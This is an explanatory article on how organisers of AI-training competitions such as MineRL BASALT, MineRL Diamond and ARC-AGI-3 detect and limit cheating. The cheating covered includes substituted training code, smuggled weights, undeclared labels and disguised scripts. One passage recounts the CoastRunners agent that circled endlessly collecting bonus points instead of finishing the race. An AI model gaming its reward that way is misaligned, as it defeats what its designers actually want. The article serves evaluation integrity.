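# Preventing cheating in competitions on learning from human feedback

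## What an entry claims and how the claim can be false

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training an AI agent on information that people give about what they want. That information can be a demonstration (a recording of what a person saw and which keys they pressed while doing the task), a label on an image, a correction, or a preference comparison, in which a person picks the better of two behaviours. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, it is more common to program a reward function, a formula that calculates points automatically. Researchers hold competitions in both kinds of training. These competitions are meant to reward a way of training, so the organisers need to know where an agent's behaviour came from as well as how good it is. An entry cheats when the agent's behaviour did not come from the training that the team declared.

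Two series of contests at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have dealt with this problem and published their rules and retrospectives. Both were set in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and build. MineRL BASALT (2021 and 2022) had no programmed score, unlike its sister contest, MineRL Diamond (2019 to 2021).

### A task without a programmed score

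In BASALT's MakeWaterfall task, the agent starts among steep hills with a bucket of water. The 2022 instructions, reprinted in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), are to "build a beautiful waterfall" and then take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent is looking at when it presses Escape and ends the episode. According to the MineRL documentation, the agent also starts with twenty blocks of cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel, and the episode is limited to 6,000 steps, or five minutes of play.

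A programmer could score part of this task with code that checks whether the bucket is empty or water is falling somewhere. But an agent trained on that score could tip the bucket out at its feet and press Escape, and nobody knows how to write "beautiful" or "scenic" as a formula. In the contest proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race. They attribute this to training that treats the reward function as the complete definition of good behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designers want. Demonstrations and comparisons provide more evidence.

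The organisers gave every team a starter agent trained by behavioural cloning, or copying the actions that people took in similar situations. On MakeWaterfall, this agent learned to walk up to existing waterfalls but typically did not make one. A possible reason, given in the proposal, is that pouring the water makes up a tiny fraction of what people do in a demonstration. A programmer can add that action with a line of code, so teams are most tempted to script the step that the agent has the most trouble learning.

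The other three tasks are similar. In FindCave, the agent has three minutes to find a natural cave without digging down from the surface. In CreateVillageAnimalPen, it has five minutes to fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house. In BuildVillageHouse, it has twelve minutes to add a house in the style of the village without damaging anything, and then turn slowly on the spot to show a viewer the walls and roof. Teams train a separate agent for each task.

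### From submission to validation

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the agents entered by KAIROS, the team that won in 2021. People had sorted about 82,000 images into categories such as caves, mountains and water, and a neural network trained on those labels classified whatever the agent was looking at. A second network, trained on the organisers' demonstrations, steered the agent to a promising spot. Hand-written code carried out the steps that the team could not get an agent to learn from data, and controlled when the agent switched from one step to the next. BASALT's rules allowed this mixture, though people disagree about how much scripting a contest about learning should allow.

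For each task, each team submitted a trained agent and the training code that the team said had produced it. The organisers ran the agents in test worlds and recorded videos. A rater (in 2021 a hired contractor) then watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill estimated each agent's skill from thousands of these choices, and the average over the four tasks decided the ranking. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, where no other team scored above 0.21. That was enough to win, even though its agent was barely better than the starter agent at finding caves.

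The organisers validated entries only after scoring them. For the entries in line for a prize, they read the training code and then ran it themselves to see whether the retrained agent behaved like the submitted one. Validation could only remove a team, and the retrained agent's performance never entered the ranking. In 2022, 63 teams took part, and the official rules, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, required validation only for the top three and the candidates for other prizes. Shah and colleagues had acknowledged in the proposal that they would never run the training code for most entries.

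### The sister contest

In MineRL Diamond, the agent starts with nothing in a random world and has fifteen minutes to obtain a diamond. It has to make a series of tools, because it needs a wooden pickaxe to dig stone, a stone pickaxe to dig iron and an iron pickaxe to dig diamond. The programmed reward starts at 1 point for the first log and rises to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. Teams also received a large set of human demonstrations to help their agents learn faster towards this known score, whereas in BASALT the demonstrations took the place of the score.

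The Diamond organisers wanted methods that would carry over to other problems, so they banned hand-made behaviour. *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021) set out the rule for the first contest, which was that a manually specified policy could not form any part of the trained model. The rules for the second contest, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, were more detailed. A team could not give its agent a ready-made action such as "walk forward for 2 seconds", award it extra points for approaching things that look like trees, or write a program that switched between two learned skills depending on whether the agent was carrying a certain item. The KAIROS agent, which was legal in BASALT, would have broken these rules in several ways.

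### The claims and the violations

A team that enters such a contest makes several claims about its agent, and each can be false in a different way. The team makes most of these claims simply by submitting under the rules.

| Claim | Violations that make it false |
|---|---|
| This code produced this agent | *Substituted training code:* the team made the agent with one program and handed in another. *Smuggled weights:* the code loads the results of earlier training and only appears to learn them. |
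| Training used only the declared data and feedback | *Undeclared demonstrations or labels:* people supplied more than the team admits. *Simulator data:* the team took information from inside the game program that the official interface does not give. |
| Training stayed within budget | *Excess compute or feedback:* the team used more machine time, more game play or more hours of human feedback than the rules allow. |
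| The permitted kind of learning produced the behaviour | *Disguised scripts:* a programmer wrote the behaviour, and the team presents it as learned. |
| The agent acts unaided at test time | *A live operator:* a person steers the agent, or feeds it hints, during the test. |
| The judging was fair | *Manipulated raters:* someone with a stake in the result casts, buys or influences the judgements. |

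Teams usually substitute training code to hide another violation. In the case Shah and colleagues had in mind, a team breaks a rule while making its agent, then writes a second program that follows the rules and submits it as the code that trained the agent. The entry then appears to satisfy every rule about training. This trick had no purpose in the final round of Diamond, because the organisers trained the agents themselves and scored the result. The worry there was that a team would hide a file of weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, among the training code. The agent could then start the official training run with most of its learning already done.

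Using simulator data in training may leave no trace in the finished agent. The game program holds facts that the screen does not show, such as whether the agent is standing in a village. A team could use that fact as a reward during training and end up with an agent that needs only the screen image to play. The proposal gives this example and prohibits the practice because the real world offers no such source of information.

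What counts as a violation depends on the contest. A script that pours the water breaks no BASALT rule, but such scripting is the central offence in Diamond. A false claim can also be an honest mistake. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the limits on hand-made behaviour in the first Diamond contest prompted many clarifying questions, and that the answers were scattered over several channels. A team can easily misread such limits, whereas a limit of eight million game frames leaves little to interpret.

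### Why a good score does not settle the matter

A score depends on what the agent did in the test. Except for the claim that the judging was fair, which concerns the score itself, an entry's claims are about how the agent came to behave as it did, and agents developed in quite different ways can perform about equally well. In the 2021 BASALT ranking, KAIROS, which had written scripts and labelled 82,000 images, came first with an average of 0.67. Obsidian came second with 0.61, and its agents had learned purely by imitating the supplied demonstrations, with no extra labels and relatively little built-in knowledge of the game. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that a second round of judging would have put the top three teams in a different order. Nobody could have told from the two averages which team had used which method.

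Newer results show the same thing in success rates. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Mirror on the BASALT tasks. Mirror uses a video model to generate the next moments of a successful attempt and learns by practice which keys and mouse movements produce them. It found a cave in 82% of attempts and completed the waterfall in 36%. When its training also included recorded human actions, those rates rose to 91% and 45%. No learning method in the comparison ever completed a pen or a house, while people succeeded at 95% to 100% on every task. The comparison also included GoUp, the 2022 BASALT winner, which combined trained image detectors with scripted actions. GoUp completed the house in 91% of attempts and the waterfall in 36%, the same waterfall rate as Mirror trained without recorded human actions.

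On the diamond task, Mirror reached a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long episodes, against 0.7% for the best earlier agent of its kind. But a hand-written program chose Mirror's current subgoal from its inventory and other facts about the player, which is much the sort of device that the 2020 Diamond rules excluded. General-purpose language models have meanwhile gone much further in the game by writing programs to play it. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents running on a Google DeepMind model defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in 27 hours and 14 minutes with no human input during the run. The agents never saw the screen, and the 2,783 programs they wrote read positions, health and inventories directly from the game. The paper's claim is that no person wrote the game logic. An entrant who cited such a run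 to claim that the agents had learned the behaviour from human feedback would be making a false claim.

A very high score can even be a reason for doubt. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of two tracks, an introductory track without the usual restrictions and a research track that kept them. The team X3 entered both. In the introductory track it hard-coded everything except chopping down trees and scored 442.38. In the research track it won with 76.97. Scripting does not explain the whole difference, because the research track also capped training and disguised the game's data. Still, the runner-up in the research track scored 22.97, so a hidden script that added a small part of the difference between X3's two scores could have decided the contest. BASALT scores do not allow even this rough test of plausibility, because they come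 from comparisons among the agents entered that year and have no meaning outside that group.

### What a false claim does to research

A solution to a video game task has little value in itself, and other researchers hope to learn from the method that produced it. The method matters less to someone who only wants the result, such as a waterfall in Minecraft. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, concede that in a field such as robotics or self-driving, a working solution is worth more than any new algorithm that comes out of it. They also argue that when teams submit finished agents without their training code, nobody can check which algorithm produced the result, and hand-built features or a very large computing budget can be mistaken for a better way of learning.

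The third-placed team in BASALT 2021, NotYourRL, shows how easily credit could go to the wrong method. It had built a system to learn a reward from preference comparisons. Short of time, the team generated the preferences by rule instead of asking people. For example, the rules always preferred a clip of a human player to a clip of the agent, and a later clip to an earlier one. The learned reward was higher for the preferred clip in more than 80% of comparisons, but training on it brought no visible improvement in behaviour, so the team submitted agents trained by imitation alone. We know this because the team reported it. If it had described its entry as originally planned, third place would have counted as evidence that preference learning works in Minecraft, even though the team's experience was closer to evidence against it.

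In the 2020 Diamond contest, the top entry scored 72.51 and the next 39.55. The organisers published both scores in their report on that year and concluded that the entries were reproducible and not specific to the contest's environment. A year later, Kanervisto and colleagues noted in a footnote that the organisers had since disqualified the top team for breaking the rules. The disqualification changes how much progress the 2021 results show. X3's winning score of 76.97 that year was 37 points above the best valid score from 2020, but less than 5 above the disqualified one. A reader who didn't know about the disqualification could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

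Later teams also build on earlier entries, which is one reason the contests require winners to publish their code. The runner-up in 2021, WinOrGoHome, started from a 2020 entry that had scored 12.79 and raised the score to 22.97. If the published code had not produced the earlier agent, WinOrGoHome would have been building on a method with no record of success.

Something similar happens outside competitions, where no organiser inspects anything. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which turns the BASALT tasks into a standing benchmark, notes that researchers had claimed to solve the diamond task with many techniques. Often the agents had received the full game state instead of the screen image, relied on extensive hand-shaping of their actions, or played in a simplified version of Minecraft.

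## Deciding which hand-made parts to allow

A script breaks the rules only if the rules ban it, so organisers have to decide early which parts of an agent programmers may write by hand. MineRL Diamond and MineRL BASALT made opposite decisions. Their experiences are fairly easy to compare because they used the same game and hosting platform and shared several organisers.

### Diamond's ban on domain knowledge

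AIcrowd's rules for the research track of Diamond 2021 required each team to train a model "without relying on human domain knowledge". Domain knowledge is whatever the team knows about the task and builds into the entry by hand. No team could meet this requirement literally, since someone has to choose the size of the network and how long to train it. The rules therefore explained the requirement with examples, most of them in pairs.

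| Part of the entry | Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A "curiosity" bonus for reaching states that are new to the agent | A bonus for approaching tree-like objects |
| Choice between skills | A controller that learns when to switch | An if-then condition, such as whether the agent carries a certain item |
| Treatment of the input | Acting on every second step from the last two observations, or rescaling observations with statistics from the data | A hand-specified edge detector, which picks out outlines in the image |

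Most of the allowed methods could move to another game unchanged. A curiosity bonus, for example, works without anyone knowing what a tree is or why a player would want one. The edge detector is an exception to this pattern, because it was banned even though it works on any image. The 2020 rules banned pre-processing that exploited knowledge of Minecraft, and the edge detector was a poor example of that. The 2021 rules banned all hard-coded processing of the input except frame-stacking, which gives the agent several recent frames at once. The 2021 rule is easier to apply, because a reviewer can see that a person wrote a filter but would have to guess whether it suits Minecraft in particular.

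For actions, the rules listed only what teams could not do, such as combining "break a log" and "place a crafting table" into one command. In 2019, all of the top nine teams shortened the list of actions in some way, for example by removing those that skilled players almost never took. By 2021, according to Kanervisto and colleagues, the rules prohibited pruning actions by hand. The second- and third-placed entries in that year's research track stayed within the rules by using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, to reduce the demonstrators' actions to a short list that the agent chose from.

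X3's two agents from 2021 were organised similarly. In the research track, one network learned which sub-task to pursue and others learned to carry out each one. In the open introductory track, a hand-written behaviour tree (a branching set of conditions and actions) handled most of this. X3 also wrote combined actions, such as "attack until the inventory changes or time runs out", and used colour filters to recognise certain blocks. Each of these would have broken a different research-track rule.

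Even in the research track, teams used knowledge of the game. WinOrGoHome, the runner-up, put more emphasis during training on moments when the non-visual part of the observation changed sharply. The organisers had scrambled those numbers to make them unreadable, but the team knew that they included the player's inventory, so a big change probably meant that the player had just made or picked up something. The team didn't write any of the agent's behaviour by hand, but it used this knowledge to guide the training. JBR_HSE, which came fourth, used less knowledge of the game. It cut every demonstration into equal stretches of time, trained one skill on each stretch, and let a learned controller choose between the skills. It scored 10.33, against 22.97 for WinOrGoHome.

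Cases like these are hard to settle from a list of examples, which helps to explain the many clarifying questions in 2019. In response, Milani and colleagues planned a single place for answers and "a more robust restriction" on domain knowledge. They also found that this ban took much more work to enforce than the limits on training time and game play.

### BASALT's permission

BASALT's organisers argued that nobody building an AI system for real use has to follow rules about method, so their contest should have as few as possible. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues called this a "no-holds-barred" approach. The only restriction on technique was that teams could not extract extra information from the game program, so they concluded that "cheating is not a significant concern". AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for 2022 explicitly allowed teams to use "hardcoded rules to move the player around"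 and computer vision to detect objects.

A contest that allows hand-written scripts still has to check every limit it keeps. Allowing scripts does remove the problem of disguised ones, since a team has no reason to hide something legal. But BASALT also capped computing and live human feedback, and a team could exceed those caps and hide it by submitting training code other than the code it used.

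Allowing hand-made parts did make the rules easier to administer. In their retrospective on the 2021 BASALT contest, Shah and colleagues report "barely any questions" about rule clarifications. They credit the use of human judges, which let them count any way of solving the task as progress. The contest was also smaller, with about 300 registered participants compared with more than 1,000 in Diamond 2019. Only about five teams did something other than modify or extend the starter code, and teams that stay close to it have little to ask about. Still, many of the questions in 2019 were about a ban that BASALT didn't have, so some of the difference must come from the rules.

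The organisers had hoped to discourage scripting without forbidding it. They chose tasks that are hard to express in code and averaged the scores over all four, so that a script written for one task would help a team little on the others. Results from both years suggest this was not enough.

### How the scripted entries won

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning KAIROS agent of 2021 in more detail. Its hand-written controller was a state machine, a program that is in one of several stages at a time and moves to another when a set condition holds. A team member who knew the tasks chose thirteen labels for what the agent might be looking at, such as "inside cave", "at the top" of a mountain or "has open space". More than half of the labels on the team's roughly 82,000 images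 were "none", and only 1.4% marked a cave in view.

Under the rules, the agent could not see its coordinates, so the team estimated them from the agent's own key presses. A Minecraft player walks 4.317 metres per second and the game runs at 20 frames per second, so each frame of walking moves the agent 0.216 metres in the direction it is facing. The estimate drifted when the agent walked into an obstacle, but it was accurate enough for the agent to return to animals it had passed earlier. To build the pen and the house, the agent ran a fixed sequence of actions that repeated what the human demonstrators had done.

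To measure how much the learned parts mattered, the team also had seven people make 268 comparisons between videos of the full agent, an "engineered" version that wandered at random instead of using the learned navigation, an agent trained purely by imitation, and human players. The skill ratings for task performance were 25.5 for the full agent, 24.2 for the engineered version, 20.3 for pure imitation and 32.6 for the humans, each with an uncertainty of 1.4 to 1.9. Removing the navigation learned from demonstrations therefore lowered the rating by about 1.3 points, which is within the uncertainty. The engineered version was about 4 points better than pure imitation, but it still used the classifier trained on hand labels, so the experiment can't separate the value of the scripts from the value of the labels. Still, the results give little reason to think that learning from demonstrations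 made the agent good.

The same raters judged which agent behaved more like a person. The engineered version scored 26.0 and the agent trained purely to imitate people scored 20.1. Goecks and colleagues attribute the gap to a hard-coded routine that got their agent out of water, where the imitation agent could get stuck. KAIROS also won the organisers' prize for the most human-like agent. So looking human in a video is poor evidence that an agent learned its behaviour from humans.

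GoUp won in 2022 with a similar design. According to Milani and colleagues, the team noticed that all four tasks consist of walking around, finding a target and doing something there. For the walking, it fine-tuned VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos and released to all the teams. To find targets, it trained detectors on hand-labelled images, including 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals and 10,000 for flat ground. It used a state machine and scripts for everything else. For house-building, GoUp wrote separate routines for pillars, walls and doors, and kept the agent facing the right way with a standard method for finding straight lines in an image.

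GoUp's average score was 0.73, and UniTeam came second with 0.13. The better of two expert human players scored 2.43. Most of GoUp's lead came from two tasks in which a fixed sequence of actions can complete much of the task. GoUp scored 1.21 on the waterfall, where the next best team had 0.43, and 1.11 on the house, where the next best had 0.04. On finding caves, which involves little besides searching, UniTeam beat GoUp 0.56 to 0.31.

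KAIROS came back in 2022 with a very different entry. It set aside the state machine and trained an agent on demonstrations and on preference comparisons between videos. From those comparisons, part of the network learned a reward R, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person prefers clip A to clip B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If two clips have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance of either choice, and if clip A's reward is higher by 2, people should choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts R until these probabilities match people's choices, and the agent then learns to earn more of that reward. This is close to what the organisers intended for the contest. The agent scored −0.36, slightly below the starter agent's −0.32, and finished ninth.

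This drop from first place to ninth does not cleanly measure how much scripting helps, because scores from different years are not comparable and every team in 2022 started with a much better model. Other teams can still see from it which choice leads to a higher rank. Milani and colleagues use KAIROS as their example of the tension between a contest's purpose and what it measures.

How much this matters depends on the contest's purpose. If it is to complete tasks for which nobody can write a reward function, GoUp's house is progress and the scripts are legitimate. BASALT's stated goal was narrower, to promote research on learning from human feedback, and a leaderboard topped by building scripts is weak evidence of progress on that. The organisers wanted both, but scored only how well the agents did the tasks.

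### Separate tracks

Diamond's organisers tried a different arrangement in 2021, running the introductory track alongside the research track. The best score in the introductory track was 645.55, against 76.97 in the research track. As with X3's own two scores, hand-made parts do not explain the whole difference. WinOrGoHome, which won the introductory track, trained on 2.5 billion game frames, about 300 times the 8 million allowed in the research track.

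WinOrGoHome's team designed a list of 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense and wrote a detailed reward. But the agent learned when to use each action by reinforcement learning, so it was not mainly a script either. Under open rules, it won after a great deal of training, finding a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. X3's largely hard-coded agent, the most heavily scripted of the leading entries, came second and found one in about 10% of its runs.

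Kanervisto and colleagues explain why a little code helps so much. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent has to craft a table, place it, look at it and give the right command, but only once per episode. Eight million steps amount to roughly 450 full episodes, so an agent in the research track had few chances to discover the sequence. A programmer can write it as a single if-then statement. Chopping down a tree, by contrast, is difficult to program because the agent must first find a tree and walk to it, but the agent gets plenty of practice. X3 left this stage to learning.

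The organisers recommend that other contests run an easy track alongside a hard one, with larger prizes for the hard one. They credit the easy track with more active participation, and submissions rose from 490 in 2020 to 1,190 in 2021. But the number of teams fell from 95 to 59 and the number of individuals from 707 to 468, so fewer people were submitting more often.

The open track gives teams that want to write scripts a legal place to do it. It also shows the organisers how well scripts can perform, which helps them judge a surprisingly good research entry. But it doesn't make the ban in the research track easier to define or enforce.

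The NetHack Challenge, also held at NeurIPS in 2021, shows what can happen when the definition is loose. NetHack is a text-based game in which a character explores a dungeon of around 50 levels and usually dies early. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that they offered separate prizes for the best "neural" and the best "symbolic" agent, to set learning against hand-written programs. The hand-written programs took the top three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, used rules like "pray when fainting from hunger, but at most once every 500 turns" to choose among strategies such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing. Its median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry.

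But that neural entry, by a team called RAPH, was largely hand-written. A trained network controlled fighting, while hard-coded routines handled exploring, eating and items, and a list of rules decided which routine was in charge. This was allowed because the track required only "substantial use" of a neural network. Anyone who took the result as a measure of learning alone would have overestimated what learning could do in NetHack. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the advantage of symbolic entries over neural ones at more than four times, possibly because they did not count RAPH as neural. They also trained larger networks on more data and found that scale alone did not close the gap.

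### Research prizes and disclosure

BASALT 2022 kept its permissive rules and added prizes for research. Each of the contest's advisors read a description of the teams' methods, watched videos of the agents and gave $1,000 to a team of their choice. They could look at the scores but did not have to go by them. Two advisors chose UniTeam, two chose a team called KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. KABasalt had also worked on learning from preferences and, like KAIROS, had scored below the starter agent. Without the research prizes, these two teams would have won no money, though their entries were among the most relevant in the contest. First place on the leaderboard was still worth $7,000, so a team that wanted prize money had good reason to write scripts.

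Diamond's organisers had done something similar in 2019. They gave one research prize to a team that used only imitation and came second, and another to a team that used only reinforcement learning and came ninth. That contest already banned scripts, so the prizes had a different purpose there. They encouraged teams to try one method alone when a mixture would probably score higher.

When the rules allow scripts, a team has no motive to pass one off as learned behaviour. A research prize for interesting learning methods brings that motive back, a drawback the organisers don't discuss, and the advisors rely mostly on the team's own description. BASALT 2022 partly addressed this by validating candidates for all prizes. Even an accurate description can cover work that isn't in the submitted agent. In 2021 the creativity prize went to NotYourRL, which had left its preference-learning system out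 of its final entry.

A third remedy is to allow hand-made parts but require teams to disclose them. Both contests made teams reveal "most details" of their methods, including source code, with exceptions for pending publications. BASALT 2022 also asked for the instructions given to the people who provided feedback. Requiring disclosure takes organisers very little effort, and it is a large part of why outsiders know how KAIROS and GoUp built their agents.

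Disclosure doesn't change the ranking, and readers can't tell from source code how much each part contributed to the score. The comparison that KAIROS ran comes much closer to showing this. Organisers could require every finalist to do something similar by running their entry once as submitted and once with the hand-written parts switched off or replaced by random choices, then publishing both results. Some entries would fail the second run, since an agent may do nothing at all without its state machine, but the failure would show how much the entry depends on those parts.

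### Software around a general model

In 2026 the same question has come up over harnesses, the software that shows a general AI model the state of a game, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in which an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. The official leaderboard at first excluded custom harnesses and gave every model the same instructions. The Decoder reports that the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence and exclude the human intelligence that goes into a system built for the task.

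The Decoder also describes a test, carried out with Duke University, that supports this policy. With a hand-crafted harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the knowledge that produced the first score must have been in the harness.

Since September 2026 the foundation has reported results under two conditions. The first is a standard harness, the same for all companies, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The second is a "provider adapter", which uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, and Faisal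 (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this also required the adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter used for the September result contains no strategy for any particular game. It gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning and would work the same way on a different set of puzzles, so it would pass the test behind most of Diamond's paired examples, which the harness in the Duke experiment would fail. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far. The fair criticism is that OpenAI designed the adapter for its own models, so a score obtained with it should not be compared with another company's score on the standard harness.

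Under its current policy, ARC Prize publishes the two kinds of result separately and labels them. It also leaves tools such as code execution off by default and declares any exception. Labelling works better for ARC Prize than it would have for BASALT, because the foundation runs the tests itself and knows which harness it used. In a contest where teams hand in complete systems, the organisers would have to rely on the teams' own labels or inspect the code.

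The foundation also runs such a contest on ARC-AGI-3, with prizes for open-source entries, and hand-made parts have done well in it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes the second-placed entry, Reki, in which a general model looks at pictures of the game and chooses the next few actions. When the program needs a fallback or exploratory click, hard-coded rules favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Diamond's rules would have banned this for much the same reason that they banned a bonus for approaching trees. But Reki's author added a setting that turns the click rules off, which is more useful than a written description because anyone can measure what the rules add.

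Software can also write a harness. In *Continual Harness*, Karten tested one that improves itself during play and found its efficiency comparable to that of a hand-crafted harness on two games. If such harnesses become common, organisers will learn less by asking whether a team used a custom harness than by asking who or what wrote it and what its author knew about the test.

### Five borderline entries

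The following classifications apply the written rules of Diamond's 2021 research track and BASALT 2022. The first three entries are real and the last two are hypothetical.

| Entry | Diamond research track | BASALT |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed building sequence that a programmer copied from demonstrations (KAIROS, 2021) | Banned | Allowed |
| Extra weight in training on moments when the inventory data changes (WinOrGoHome, 2021) | Accepted | Allowed |
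| A learned agent whose action probabilities a programmer adjusts after certain events (voggite, 2022) | Banned | Allowed |
| A network trained on recordings of a scripted bot | Banned | Allowed, within the data limits |
| A general language model that writes its own control program | Unclear, probably banned | Unclear, probably banned |

KAIROS's building sequence came from human demonstrations, so in a loose sense the agent was imitating people. But a programmer chose the sequence and decided when it should start, and Diamond's rules exclude manually specified actions. UniTeam's 2022 entry did something similar automatically. It searched the demonstrations for the moment most like the current one and copied the recorded actions for up to 128 steps, stopping earlier if the two situations became too different. That method would arguably comply with Diamond's rules, except for its use of a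 network trained on Minecraft videos.

Voggite, which came third in BASALT 2022, trained its agent by imitation and then identified by hand certain actions that mark a new stage of the task. For example, once the agent started building, the program made it less likely to walk forward. This is a milder intervention than a script because the agent still drew its actions from what it had learned. However, it is also an if-then rule based on knowledge of the task, and Diamond's text has no exception for small rules of this kind.

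The network trained on a bot's recordings does learn, but it learns to copy a script. Piterbarg and colleagues did this openly in NetHack, using the AutoAscend bot to generate demonstrations for their networks. In Diamond, such an entry would be against the rules because teams could use only the organisers' dataset. BASALT allowed hard-coded rules and small datasets added by teams, so the entry would be legal there as long as the bot had played through the official interface. The team would be cheating only if it said that the demonstrations came from people.

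Language models are the hardest case. Both sets of rules excluded outside models trained on Minecraft data, except that BASALT allowed VPT, and a current general model has almost certainly been trained on many guides to the game. Yet the organisers of Diamond's 2021 research track accepted the third-placed team's agent, which was built on GPT-2, an early language model, so they evidently did not consider a general text model off limits in itself. But a model that can produce the recipe for an iron pickaxe can supply the knowledge that the ban was meant to keep out. The clause on actions doesn't settle the case, since it covers only what someone has "manually specified". If the model writes "when you have three planks and two sticks, craft a pickaxe", no person has specified the rule, but the agent is still following the kind of rule that Diamond banned.

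## Limiting the human input and data behind an entry

Whether or not a contest allows scripts, its organisers have to limit how much human help goes into training. Otherwise a team that pays people to label images for a thousand hours could beat a team with a better method. BASALT limited both the time people spent giving feedback while an agent trained and the size of the files a team uploaded. The organisers could enforce the time limit because they supplied the feedback themselves. The size limit kept out large models but hardly restricted human input.

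### The limits in BASALT 2022

AIcrowd's rules for 2022 contained five main limits on feedback and data.

| Limit | Purpose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of live feedback across all four tasks | Affordable retraining, a fair chance for small teams, efficient use of people's time | Contractors hired by the organisers give the feedback during retraining |
| Instructions of at most ten pages | Anyone fluent in English can give the feedback | The contractors work from the team's document |
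| 30 MB of uploaded data and models | No large pretrained models or datasets | Organisers remove larger files and inspect the code |
| Public models only if available on 1 July 2022 | No team can publish its own model during the contest and then use it as a public one | Organisers inspect the code of likely winners |
| No models trained on Minecraft, except the VPT models provided | Teams can use general image models without importing skill at the game | Organisers inspect the code of likely winners |

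Shah and colleagues gave the three purposes of the feedback limit in the proposal and applied them to the computing limit as well. They first considered allowing about five hours of feedback for each task. The final rules allowed ten hours for all four tasks, half as much.

To use live feedback, a team writes a training program that pauses for human input, for example by showing a person two clips and asking which is better. During retraining, a contractor connects remotely to the training machine and answers. The program can request feedback in batches, such as ten minutes every hour. It may have to wait a few hours for a contractor, but the wait doesn't count towards the four days of computing. The rules warned that contractors might find it hard to play Minecraft well over a remote connection, so live feedback suits comparisons better than demonstrations. If each comparison takes 30 seconds,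 ten hours is enough for 1,200, or 300 for each task.

A team could still break the limit when training the agent it submits, for example by using fifty hours of live feedback and declaring ten. But the contractors give only ten hours of feedback during retraining, so if the extra forty hours mattered, the retrained agent will probably perform worse than the submitted one.

### Labels and demonstrations made in advance

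The ten-hour limit covers only feedback that people give while the training program runs. Teams upload any labels or demonstrations they collected beforehand as files, subject only to the file cap and the duty to disclose the method.

In 2021, according to the retrospective by Shah and colleagues, none of the top teams used live feedback. The winning team, KAIROS, had labelled 81,888 images in advance. At one image a second, this would take almost 23 hours, more than twice the limit on live feedback, though a tool that labels several frames at once would be faster. None of this time counted towards the limit, and KAIROS broke no rule. The limit was partly meant to stop teams from winning through the quantity of human feedback, but it did not apply to the largest known set of labels in the contest.

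Teams had good reasons to prefer labels made in advance. Their own members could make the labels, correct mistakes and take as long as they liked. To collect live feedback, a team had to build an interface, write instructions and trust strangers on a slow connection to follow them.

The organisers wanted to allow such data, and in the proposal they encouraged teams to find extra sources of human feedback. The contest page (AIcrowd, 2021) suggested how teams could record their own demonstrations. Extra labels therefore broke BASALT's rules only if a team hid them or exceeded the file cap. Hiding them would mislead other researchers about how much data a method needs. Each task in 2021 came with 40 to 80 demonstrations, and a method that seems to need only those looks much more efficient than one that needed several hundred more.

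Diamond's research track had a stricter rule. Under AIcrowd's 2021 rules, teams could train only on the dataset provided, though they could also use public models that had never been trained on Minecraft. One team asked whether it could choose which parts of the dataset to use. An organiser replied on AIcrowd's forum that fine-grained selection was not allowed in the research track unless a trained neural network did the selecting. The restriction makes sense because a person who picks out the best recordings is labelling each one as good or bad. It is also very hard to enforce, since the only trace of manual selection may be a short list of file names.

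### What fits under a file cap

In the final round of Diamond 2019, a program deleted every file over 4 MB from the submitted code. Milani and colleagues explain that this was to stop teams from including pretrained models. By 2021 the cap had risen to 30 MB, and its stated aim was to keep out weights that a team had already trained on the contest's data. Diamond's organisers also blocked the submitted code from outside networks while it ran, with exceptions for approved public models. Otherwise the code could have downloaded files that the size cap was meant to keep out.

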